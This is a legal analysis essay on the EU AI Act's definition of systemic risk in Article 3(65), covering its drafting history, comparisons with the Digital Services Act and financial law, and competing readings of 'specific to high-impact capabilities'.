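# The definition of systemic risk in the EU AI Act, element by element

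## What does the definition say, and what depends on it?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August of that year. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives software that sorts CVs or scores exams as examples of high-risk uses. Chapter V deals with the large models underneath many such products, and it places its heaviest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk".

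Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one dense sentence, and a careful lawyer can read several parts of it in more than one way.

### Models, systems and providers

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, but Recital 97 describes models as components of systems. (A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that explains the rules but is not itself a rule.) A model becomes a system once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model.

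Systemic risk concerns only general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these models, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act after this year's changes. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. "Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission uses a rule of thumb. According to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model qualifies if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer.

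The duties fall on the model's provider, which Article 3(3) defines as whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. They apply to any provider that makes its model available on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Companies that modify or fine-tune someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

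### The sentence and its five elements

Article 3(65) begins with "a risk" and then piles qualifications onto it. They come to five elements:

1. Specificity: the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. Market impact: it is a risk "having a significant impact on the Union market".
3. Reach: that impact may be "due to their reach".
4. Negative effects: or it may be due to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on any of five interests, namely public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
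5. Propagation: the definition closes with the words "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The definition is a poorly constructed sentence. For example, its closing words could describe the risk, the impact or the negative effects. The other definitions in Article 3 don't help much, because none of them covers "reach", "value chain" or "significant impact". In ordinary usage, a model's reach is how widely people use it, directly or through products built on it. Its value chain is the series of actors from the model's provider, through the companies that build on the model, to the people who use the result.

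Two of the terms have their own definitions. Under Article 3(2), a risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A remote chance of an engineered epidemic and a near-certain stream of petty fraud are both risks in this sense. The definition fits slightly awkwardly into Article 3(65), because a combination of probability and severity cannot affect a market, only the harm itself can. The sensible reading is that a systemic risk is the prospect of harm with the effects that Article 3(65) describes, so it can exist before any harm has occurred.

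The other defined term, "high-impact capabilities", means capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models (Article 3(64)). The standard is relative to those models, not to a list of dangerous skills or a fixed score, so it rises as the best models improve. A model that met it in 2024 may fall well short of it today.

In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. This description is much easier to follow than the legal definition, partly because it leaves things out, including the definition's express reference to the Union market.

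### What turns on the words

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties under the Act, mostly about documentation and copyright. If the model counts as one with systemic risk, the provider has four more under Article 55, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists:

- evaluating the model, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
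- assessing and mitigating possible systemic risks;
- monitoring, reporting and addressing serious incidents;
- keeping up an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Article 51 governs which models these are, with a presumption of high-impact capabilities for any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The defined term also appears in providers' duties. Article 55, as reproduced in RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". It also requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", along with their sources in the development, marketing or use of the model. The definition therefore matters even to a company that is certain its model is covered. If the company concludes that its model's ability to write fraudulent emails is not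 a systemic risk, Article 55 does not oblige it to assess or mitigate that danger, though other laws might.

Models with systemic risk also lose some exemptions. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from several of the ordinary duties, such as drawing up technical documentation, but under Article 53(2) this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains, citing Recital 97, that a provider who builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service has normally placed the model on the market. An exception covers models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but not models with systemic risk.

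Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

### Who decides what it means

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning of Article 3(65) with binding force. A provider can bring a dispute there by challenging a Commission decision, such as a fine or the designation of its model as one with systemic risk. The General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts, hears these challenges first. A national judge who needs to know what the definition means can also refer the question to the Court of Justice.

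The Court interprets a provision of EU legislation by looking at its wording, its context, and the purpose of the rules it belongs to. It used this formula in *Merck v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (1983) and has repeated it many times since. Drafting history can also help, as the Court accepted in *Wightman* (2018). For Article 3(65), the context includes the neighbouring definitions, Articles 51 and 55, and the recitals, which can clarify a rule but cannot override it.

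The Act's purpose probably does not settle by itself whether a systemic risk must always affect the market or whether serious harm to people is enough. Article 1 gives the Act several aims, including a better-functioning internal market, which supports the first reading, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, which supports the second.

The Act is equally authentic in all 24 official EU languages, so the English text has no special status, whatever language the negotiators worked in. The Court of Justice held in *CILFIT* (1982) that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions. Where they diverge, it held in *Bouchereau* (1977), the text must be interpreted by the purpose and general scheme of the rules. An argument based on the position of a comma in the English text is therefore weak until someone has checked the French and German versions.

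Until the Court rules, companies have two other documents to go by. One is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They bind neither courts nor providers, but they matter a good deal in practice because the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models and can be expected to enforce the Act as it reads it. The Commission is also not free to ignore them, because the Court held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that an institution that departs from its published guidelines may breach general principles of law such as equal treatment.

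The other document is the Code of Practice, also from July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. Signing it is voluntary. A provider that follows the Code can rely on it to show compliance, but this gives less protection than following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming that the provider complies. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and as of that update the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Under *Article 55*, a provider that does not follow the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, most companies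 will therefore work with the Code's understanding of systemic risk, even though no court has to accept it.

### The position in December 2026

The relevant parts of the Act took effect in stages. The definitions in Article 3 have applied since 2 February 2025. EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended Article 113, gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for Chapter V, which includes the duties in Article 55, and a date one year later for the fines in Article 101. Providers therefore had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce until 2 August 2026, the day Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Under Article 111(3), providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line, a deadline that EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU)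 2024/1689* (2024) also records.

Legislators have amended the Act once, through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. It mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems. In Article 3, it rewrites the definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions of smaller companies. It does not change Articles 3(64) and 3(65), Articles 51 to 55, or Article 101.

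The Omnibus change closest to systemic risk is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal validity through an implementing act; it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. Recital 41 of the Omnibus justifies this by citing the codes' "limited legal effect".

The Omnibus left the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) unchanged, but this is weak evidence that the legislators found it clear. They rewrote "safety component" because the old wording did not provide "the necessary clarity" (Recital 7), so they might also have rewritten Article 3(65) if they had found it unclear. However, the Omnibus made targeted repairs, mostly to the rules on high-risk systems, and leaving a sentence alone is not the same as endorsing a particular reading of it.

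Very likely, no court has ruled on the definition yet. The Commission has been able to fine model providers for only four months. A provider could in principle have challenged a designation decision from August 2025 onwards, but General Court cases commonly take about a year and a half, so even an early challenge would probably still be pending.

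## Where did the wording come from?

No court has ruled on Article 3(65), so the drafts and the older laws behind them are some of the best clues to its meaning. The drafts show that negotiators put the definition together in a hurry. In late November 2023 it resembled the definition of systemic risk in EU financial law. By 6 December it used the vocabulary of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, and a phrase from a rule negotiators had just deleted. A few more words changed, apparently without any published explanation, before the European Parliament voted in March 2024.

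### Two and a half years without the concept

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no concept of systemic risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the proposal sorted AI by use and expected little from companies that supplied models beyond cooperation with the companies that built systems on them. In the Council, which represents the member states' governments, the Slovenian presidency left general-purpose AI out and the French presidency then brought it in. Under the Czech presidency, the Council settled on applying some of the high-risk requirements to it, with the details to follow in a later act. A provider could have avoided those requirements by banning high-risk uses in its terms. The Council adopted that position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

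The Parliament's position came later, in June 2023, and went further. It would have required providers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. But it had no special tier for models with systemic risk.

That tier came out of the trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. In autumn 2023 the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, France and Germany opposed the proposal because they wanted the law to focus on the risks of AI systems. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice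 for models with systemic risks.

### The first definition

On 28 November the Spanish presidency sent the member states' ambassadors a full draft of the rules for AI models, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft defined "systemic risk at Union level" as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities and "with the potential to cause serious negative impact" on "products, capital and services" and on society as a whole. It gave risks to national security, public policy and public health as examples.

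Most of this wording is the language of the single market. The EU treaties guarantee the free movement of goods, persons, services and capital, and let member states restrict movement on grounds of public policy, public security or public health. The November definition largely rearranges those two lists.

The November draft also had a definition for the models themselves, which was later dropped. It tied their systemic risks to the fact that their "outputs may not be known and understood" when a company develops and releases them. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act uses systemic risk as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do, rather than as a category anyone can measure. The November draft is better evidence for this view than anything in the final definition.

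The November text put reach and market impact in the classification rule, not in the definition. The rule gave two main tests for a model with systemic risk. One was high-impact capabilities, with a presumption for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The other was "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", with a presumption for models available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If a model met either test, its provider had to notify the Commission.

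### Eight days later

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, the negotiating text of 6 December, keeps the definition's opening words about high-impact capabilities and replaces nearly everything after them. It also lowers the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and removes the reach test from the classification rule.

The new definition kept the reach test. It requires a risk "having a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which repeats the deleted test almost word for word. The pronoun shows that the wording was moved from the classification rule, where "its reach" meant the model's reach, because in the definition "its" grammatically refers to the risk, which makes little sense. The drafters also forgot to update a cross-reference in the classification rule. The new point (b) still refers to "points a) and b)", so with the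 old point (b) gone, it refers to itself.

The drafts suggest that negotiators included "significant impact on the internal market" because they had dropped reach as a separate route into the top tier and wanted to keep it somewhere. The phrase therefore probably does not reflect a considered view that systemic risks are economic. The negotiators also kept the figure of 10,000 business users, as one of the criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model.

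The circumstances made careful drafting difficult. The final trilogue began at 3pm on 6 December, and Agence Europe reported that the negotiators had dealt with foundation models within the first 22 hours. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct in place of binding rules, so whether to impose duties at all was a much bigger dispute than how to define the risk. According to its header, the 6 December text marks changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", which suggests that the Commission wrote at least some of the earlier versions.

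The table sets the three versions side by side.

| Part of the definition | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | Final Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | "systemic risk at Union level" | "systemic risk at Union level" | "systemic risk" |
| Capabilities | "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | unchanged | unchanged |
| Market | "products, capital and services" | "significant impact on the internal market" | "significant impact on the Union market" |
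| Reach | only in the classification rule | "due to its reach" | "due to their reach" |
| Link to the harm | "with the potential to cause" | "and with" | "or due to" |
| Interests | society as a whole, national security, public policy, public health | public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | unchanged |
| Spread | absent | "propagated at scale across the value chain" | unchanged |

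### The last changes

The political deal did not change the 6 December definition, which appears word for word in the consolidated text of 26 January, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* records that the ambassadors endorsed the deal a week later, on 2 February. But the text that the Parliament adopted on 13 March, reproduced in a later Council document, has today's wording, so the changes date from the seven weeks after 26 January.

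The lawyer-linguists, the institutions' staff who tidy the legal drafting and make the language versions match, probably made these changes. The January text was expressly subject to their revision. Their job is to correct the wording without changing the substance, so if they did make the changes, these were not supposed to alter the deal.

Three of the four changes look like tidying. The first removed "at Union level" from the defined term. The phrase survives in the assessment duty of Article 55(1)(b) and in Article 56(2), on what codes of practice should cover. A provider could argue that those words now add a condition, so that it may ignore a risk confined to one member state. The drafting history makes this argument weak. In December the words were part of the defined term, and Article 55(1)(b) used that term. When the revisers shortened it in Article 3, they seem not to have made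 the same change throughout the rest of the Act. But a court starts from the text as it stands and generally prefers not to treat words as surplus.

The second change turned "internal market" into "Union market". "Internal market" is the treaties' term for an area without internal frontiers. "Union market" is the usual term in EU product law, and the Act uses it to define "placing on the market" and "making available on the market". The revisers probably wanted Article 3 to be consistent. Recital 111 and Annex XIII still refer to the internal market when they deal with reach, so it would be odd to give the two terms different meanings.

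The third change repaired the pronoun. "Their reach" can refer to the models, as the original reach test did.

The fourth change is the most important. The December text joined the market impact and the negative effects with "and with", so a risk needed both. The final text uses "or due to" instead, which leaves open whether a market impact is always required.

### The words that match the Digital Services Act

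The DSA had used "systemic risk" in EU digital law a year before these negotiations. It imposes special duties on very large online platforms and search engines, which Article 33 defines as those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 34(1), their providers must assess the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. It lists four categories:

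- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

For the last three, the DSA uses the phrase "actual or foreseeable negative effects". The AI Act adds "reasonably" before "foreseeable", and its 2021 proposal already contained the phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Of the five interests in Article 3(65), the DSA's list also includes fundamental rights, public security and public health, but not safety or society as a whole. "Safety" appears alongside health and fundamental rights throughout the AI Act, and "society as a whole" was already in the November draft.

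The DSA's recitals add detail to the list. Under Recital 79, platforms should consider how severe and how probable a harm is, and could assess whether it might affect many people, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to remedy. Recitals 80 to 83 cover the four categories in turn. Recital 80 addresses whether illegal content can spread rapidly and widely, and Recital 83 mentions disinformation campaigns about public health. But neither the articles nor the recitals define what makes a risk systemic, so platforms have to work that out from the listed subjects and factors.

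### The words that match financial law

Finance does have a definition of systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the concept through the banking literature of the 1980s and 1990s into EU law. It became prominent there after the 2008 crisis, when the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system. Article 2(c) of the Board's founding law, Regulation 1092/2010, defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" with the potential for serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy (the part that makes and sells things).

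Systemic risk has a fairly precise meaning in finance. Hacker and colleagues quote the economists Kaufman and Scott, who described it as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system, "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". For example, a bank fails and cannot repay the banks that lent to it, some of those fail in turn, and depositors elsewhere panic and withdraw their money, even though each bank might have been sound on its own. If one bank collapses and the others carry on as before, its customers may lose a lot of money, but the risk was not systemic.

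Article 3(65) refers to propagation, which is something like contagion, but it does not name the system that might break down. That system could be the economy, the health service, the information environment, or the chain of products built on a model. Carey also points out that in finance the danger comes from links inside the financial system, whereas many risks of general-purpose AI come from how models interact with society. For example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen can cause a catastrophe without any failure spreading from one AI company to another.

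The table compares the three laws.

| | Digital Services Act | Financial law (2010 wording) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | list of four categories, no definition | definition | definition |
| System that may fail | none named | the financial system | none named |
| Source of the risk | design, functioning or use of a very large service | disruption in the financial system | high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models |
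| Words for the harm | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" | "serious negative consequences" | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" |
| What suffers | fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and others | internal market and real economy | public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole |
| Role of the market | none | one of the things harmed | the place where the risk has its impact |
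| Who has to act | platforms and search engines with 45 million users | a public supervisory body | providers of models with systemic risk |

### Borrowing and resemblance

The evidence of borrowing is strongest for the DSA, though shared words do not prove copying. Kutterer, writing a month after the deal, reported that it drew on elements of the DSA and of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 competition law for the biggest technology companies. She was working from a leaked draft and notes that the Commission's own proposals were not public, so this is partly her reading of the text. Her main example from the DSA is its structure, with light duties for all providers and heavier ones for the largest, rather than its wording.

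The drafts also support her on the wording. In the presidency's November note, one of the recitals on how the AI Act should fit with the DSA refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes". Eight days later, nearly the same formula appeared in the definition of systemic risk. The drafters were clearly working with the DSA, so coincidence is unlikely, though no known document records a decision to take the formula from it.

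The case for the DMA as a source is nearly as good, and it concerns the words about the market. Under Article 3 of the DMA, a company can be a "gatekeeper" only if it has "a significant impact on the internal market", the same phrase as in the November reach test. One of the DMA's thresholds is 10,000 business users in the EU, which is also the number in that test. Kutterer also sees the DMA as a model for the procedure that lets a provider argue against classification. If the phrase does come from the DMA, it was originally a test for companies. The DMA presumes that a company has a significant impact if its turnover or stock market value is high enough and it offers the same service in at least three member states. Article 3(65) of the AI Act applies the phrase to a risk and gives no figures.

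The only evidence that the wording came from financial regulation is resemblance. The November draft referred to a risk "with the potential to cause serious negative impact", and the 2010 regulation refers to one with the potential for "serious negative consequences". A drafter who needed to define systemic risk quickly might well have looked up the existing EU definition. But the similarity largely disappeared on 6 December, leaving only the name, the reference to a market and a general notion of spread. Hacker and colleagues show that finance shaped the idea of systemic risk in EU law, but not that it shaped the wording of the AI Act's definition.

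The definition's closing words about the value chain probably come from the AI Act's own drafts. The 2021 proposal already referred to the complexity of the AI value chain, and under the November draft, codes of practice were expected to take into account how risks "emerge and materialize along the AI value chain".

### Does the old meaning come with the words?

There is a reasonable argument that "negative effects on fundamental rights" has the same meaning in the AI Act as in the Digital Services Act. In *Football Association Premier League* (2011), the Court of Justice held that concepts in a group of related copyright directives must have the same meaning unless the legislator has expressed a different intention in a specific context. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act are also related. The same institutions adopted them within two years, under the same treaty power to harmonise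 national laws for the internal market. The Commission supervises both the very large platforms and the providers of general-purpose AI models, and some companies are both. If the phrase meant one thing for Google's search engine and another for the model inside it, Google would have to assess the same chatbot twice, using a different meaning each time.

One argument against reading the DSA's meaning of "systemic risk" into the AI Act is that EU law allows one word to have several meanings. In *Martínez Sala* (1998), the Court held that Community law had no single definition of "worker" because the meaning depended on the area in question. Article 3 of the AI Act also defines its terms "for the purposes of this Regulation", which leaves less room to import meanings from other laws. The DSA offers little meaning to import anyway, because it never defined the term.

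The laws also have different purposes. The DSA regulates services that carry other people's content to an audience. The financial definition is for a supervisory board, which uses it to decide what to monitor and responds to risks with warnings and recommendations. The board can work with a vague definition because it can investigate before deciding how serious a risk is. Vagueness is a bigger problem in the AI Act, where a company has to apply the definition in advance and can be fined for getting it wrong.

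Where the AI Act repeats a DSA phrase about a kind of harm, the DSA is a fair guide to what the phrase includes. For instance, the DSA's provision on fundamental rights mentions non-discrimination, and it would be strange if the AI Act's list excluded that right. The factors in the DSA's Recital 79 fit well with the AI Act's definition of risk as probability combined with severity. But a harm covered by the DSA is not necessarily systemic under the AI Act, because Article 3(65) of the AI Act has conditions that the DSA lacks.

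The measurement of risk is an example of a partial fit. In a study on disinformation and the war in Ukraine that the Commission published in 2023, the more dangerous the content was, the smaller the audience needed for a systemic risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* takes this as a hint of how the Commission might approach models, but warns that the method does not transfer directly, since a model's output isn't automatically public in the way a post on a platform is. The logic seems right for some AI risks, since a single user with instructions for a nerve agent may be enough to create a systemic risk.

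The financial meaning of "systemic risk" should carry very little weight in interpreting the Act. If a court required a whole system to break down before calling an AI risk systemic, it would be adding a condition that the legislators left out. It would also first have to decide which system had to break down.

Hacker and colleagues think the older Digital Services Act (DSA) handles systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They make three main criticisms of the AI Act. First, it confines systemic risk to the most advanced models, while the DSA has no such limit for "advanced" platforms. Second, as the best models improve, an older model can drop out of the definition although its risks have not changed. Third, the definition refers to the market, which the DSA does not do even though it has the same legal basis. They also note that the DSA deals with risks that spread between users, while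 the AI Act deals with risks that spread down the value chain.

The criticism of the market words is convincing, especially given how those words seem to have got into the definition. The comparison on coverage is a little generous to the DSA, because a platform with 44 million users can do much the same harm as one with 46 million, but only the larger one has to assess it. The DSA's real advantage is that its user cut-off is in Article 33, as a rule about who has duties, rather than in the concept of systemic risk. The DSA therefore doesn't imply that small platforms can't cause systemic harm. Hacker and colleagues want the AI Act to make the same separation.

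### Recital 118

Recital 118 of the AI Act connects the two laws. It covers models embedded in very large platforms and search engines. The November note contained a draft of the recital, so it predates the definition's current wording. According to the recital, a platform that embeds an AI model already has to manage systemic risks under the DSA, and that work extends to the model. The AI Act's "corresponding obligations" should therefore be "presumed to be fulfilled" unless "significant systemic risks" that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

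Suppose Google puts a Gemini model into its search engine. Under the DSA, Google has to consider whether the model's answers spread false medical advice to millions of people, and the recital suggests that it need not repeat that assessment under the AI Act. If the same model can also help a user design a pathogen, Google would still have to assess that risk under Article 55, because it has little to do with how a search engine distributes information and fits the DSA's categories badly at best.

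The recital is also evidence that the legislators thought the two laws' concepts of systemic risk overlapped but were not identical. If the concepts were unrelated, a DSA assessment could never stand in for one under the AI Act. There would also be no reason to mention systemic risks outside the DSA if the concepts were the same.

The presumption is less reliable as a shortcut for companies, because it appears only in a recital, and a recital cannot cancel a duty that Article 55 imposes. It also covers only "corresponding" duties. The DSA has counterparts to the duty to assess and mitigate risks, but nothing obviously equivalent to the AI Act's duty to protect the model against theft.

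Kutterer raised doubts while the text was still provisional. The recital seems to assume that the platform developed the model, which is often untrue. Microsoft's search engine Bing has used OpenAI's models, and Microsoft's assessment of Bing is a poor reason to presume that OpenAI has fulfilled its own duties, particularly when OpenAI sells the same models to thousands of other customers. The recital also assumes that the embedded model has high-impact capabilities. A platform can create the same risks with a smaller model, but then no Article 55 duties apply and only the DSA addresses those risks.

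The Commission has since moved further towards relying on the DSA. According to Hacker and colleagues, Recital 15 of its proposal for the Digital Omnibus assigned advance investigations of such combined services to the Commission's DSA team. They accept putting the DSA first only if the assessment covers how the model and the platform affect each other. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced non-consensual sexual images at scale. Testing only the model would have missed how fast X could spread the images, and reviewing only X's ordinary content moderation would have missed how easily Grok could make them. They propose that platforms reassess their existing risks in light of the AI, that model providers reassess theirs in light of the platform, and that both look for new risks that arise only from the combination. Recital 118 does not clearly provide for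 any of these steps.

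## What does it mean for a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities?

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act first requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Even a huge harm that affects every member state is therefore not a systemic risk if it has too little to do with those capabilities. The Digital Services Act has no equivalent condition.

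How much this requirement excludes depends on how strictly "specific" is read. On a strict reading, providers have to assess only a handful of dangers that ordinary models do not pose, while a loose reading would have them assess most of what can go wrong with a language model, even invented facts and biased job references.

"Specific to" can mean "found only in", as when a vet calls a disease specific to sheep. It can also mean something weaker, like "tied to", as in advice specific to your situation. The French and German texts use *spécifique* and *spezifisch*, which are ambiguous in the same way, so comparing them doesn't settle which meaning applies.

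### Category, level or presence

Hacker and colleagues identify at least three possible readings. Under the narrowest, the category reading, a risk is systemic only if that kind of risk exists in the most advanced models and nowhere else. This is arguably the most natural meaning of the words. The introduction to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) goes a little further, describing systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This wording ties the risk to the models themselves, whereas the Act ties it to capabilities.

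Under the category reading, almost no risk would count as specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues point out that older models can also assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and bioterrorism. Recital 110 of the Act includes discriminatory content and disinformation among its examples of systemic risk, and producing these doesn't require one of the best models. The category reading is probably wrong, since it rules out so many of the legislators' own examples.

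Whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities also depends on how narrowly someone describes it. Many models pose a risk of "help with cyberattacks", but very few may pose a risk of "finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a hospital network without human help". A provider would choose the first description and a regulator the second, and the Act gives no way to decide between them.

On the level reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones, even if both pose the same kind of risk. This fits Article 3(2), which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Hacker and colleagues use the example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An older model may give an attacker some help, but the risk is still specific to high-impact capabilities if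 the newest models give much more.

Another argument for the level reading relies on Recital 110, which says that systemic risks increase "with model capabilities and model reach". This makes systemic risk a matter of degree, but it supports the level reading less than it seems to. If systemic risks increase with capabilities, weaker models presumably pose some too, and a model's reach has nothing to do with how advanced it is. Recital 111 is better evidence because it states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

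Under the presence reading, which is the widest, a risk only has to stem from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if many other models have it too. Producing text and generating images would count, so hallucinations (a model's invented facts) and large-scale discrimination could be systemic risks. Article 3(64) gives this reading some support because it covers capabilities that "match" those of the best models. A small model that can write a polite letter as well as the best one matches it in that respect.

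Article 51 is the main obstacle to the presence reading. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, calls for evaluating high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The presence reading would make these tools unnecessary, because it doesn't take a benchmark to find out whether a language model can produce text. It would also make the presumption at 10^25 FLOP pointless, since models trained with a hundredth of that compute can write.

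The Commission's guidelines also fit the presence reading badly. Under paragraph 34, a provider can show that its model presents no systemic risks by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If writing text were such a capability, every language model would have it. Hacker and colleagues add that the Code of Practice defines the relevant capabilities narrowly, for example as offensive cyber capabilities.

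They would prefer a more open rule, because they think less advanced models can also create systemic risks, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. That conclusion is probably right. The level reading lets "specific" narrow the definition without excluding nearly every risk, and it is the only one of the three readings that relies much on the Act's definition of risk.

The Code is slightly awkward evidence for the reading that a risk is specific whenever it rises steeply with capability. According to Hacker and colleagues, the Code makes specificity an essential characteristic of a systemic risk and lists "capability-dependent" separately, as one that only contributes. On that reading, the Code would contain nearly the same test twice, once as a requirement and once as an optional factor.

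### An example with numbers

Suppose, without AI, there is a 1.0% chance each year of a cyberattack that shuts down a whole region's hospitals and does €10 billion of damage. An older model raises the chance to 1.1%, and a frontier model (one of the most advanced at the time) raises it to 3%.

The severity is the same in all three cases, so the expected damage is €100 million a year without AI, €110 million with the older model and €300 million with the frontier model. The older model adds €10 million a year and the frontier model adds €200 million, which is 20 times as much.

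On the category reading, the risk is not systemic, because the older model contributes to the same kind of attack, even if only slightly. On the level reading, the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, since a 20-fold difference is surely significant. It is also specific on the presence reading, because it stems from the ability to write code, which the frontier model has. On this reading, it doesn't matter that the older model can also write code.

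Now suppose that the older model is just as dangerous, so that either model would raise the chance to 3%. The answers under the category and presence readings stay the same. The answer under the level reading changes from yes to no, even though the frontier model still adds the same €200 million a year.

| Reading | Older model 1.1%, frontier model 3% | Both models 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Category | not specific | not specific |
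| Level | specific | not specific |
| Presence | specific | specific |

(A risk that passes this test still has to meet the definition's other conditions.)

Hacker and colleagues accept that, under the level reading, a frontier provider can escape a duty because somebody else's product is dangerous too. This is the best argument against that reading. The reading also gives providers a reason to publicise how much harm older models can do.

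A partial defence is that criminals need only one model. If the older one is freely available and just as useful to them, safeguards on the frontier model alone would achieve little, because the chance of an attack may stay near 3% regardless.

This defence fails for harms that add up. If two models each screen out qualified women from job applications, they harm different applicants, and fixing either model helps. The level reading is therefore weakest on discrimination and hallucinations, two of the risks that Hacker and colleagues most want the Act to cover. They also cite real cases of serious harm from models far behind the frontier, such as "nudification", in which image models produce fake nude pictures of real people.

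How bad this result is depends on why the older model is equally dangerous. Perhaps it lags behind the most advanced models in most respects but is as good at hacking. In that case its hacking ability "matches" theirs, so the older model arguably has a high-impact capability itself under Article 3(64). The risk would still be specific to high-impact capabilities, because both models would have them.

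But if the two models are equally dangerous because the harm takes no advanced skill, the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The definition would then cover dangerous hacking but not most bias. This line is more sensible than one that depends only on whether another model is as dangerous, though it still leaves out a lot of harm. Drawing it this way means comparing models skill by skill, which the wording allows but does not clearly require.

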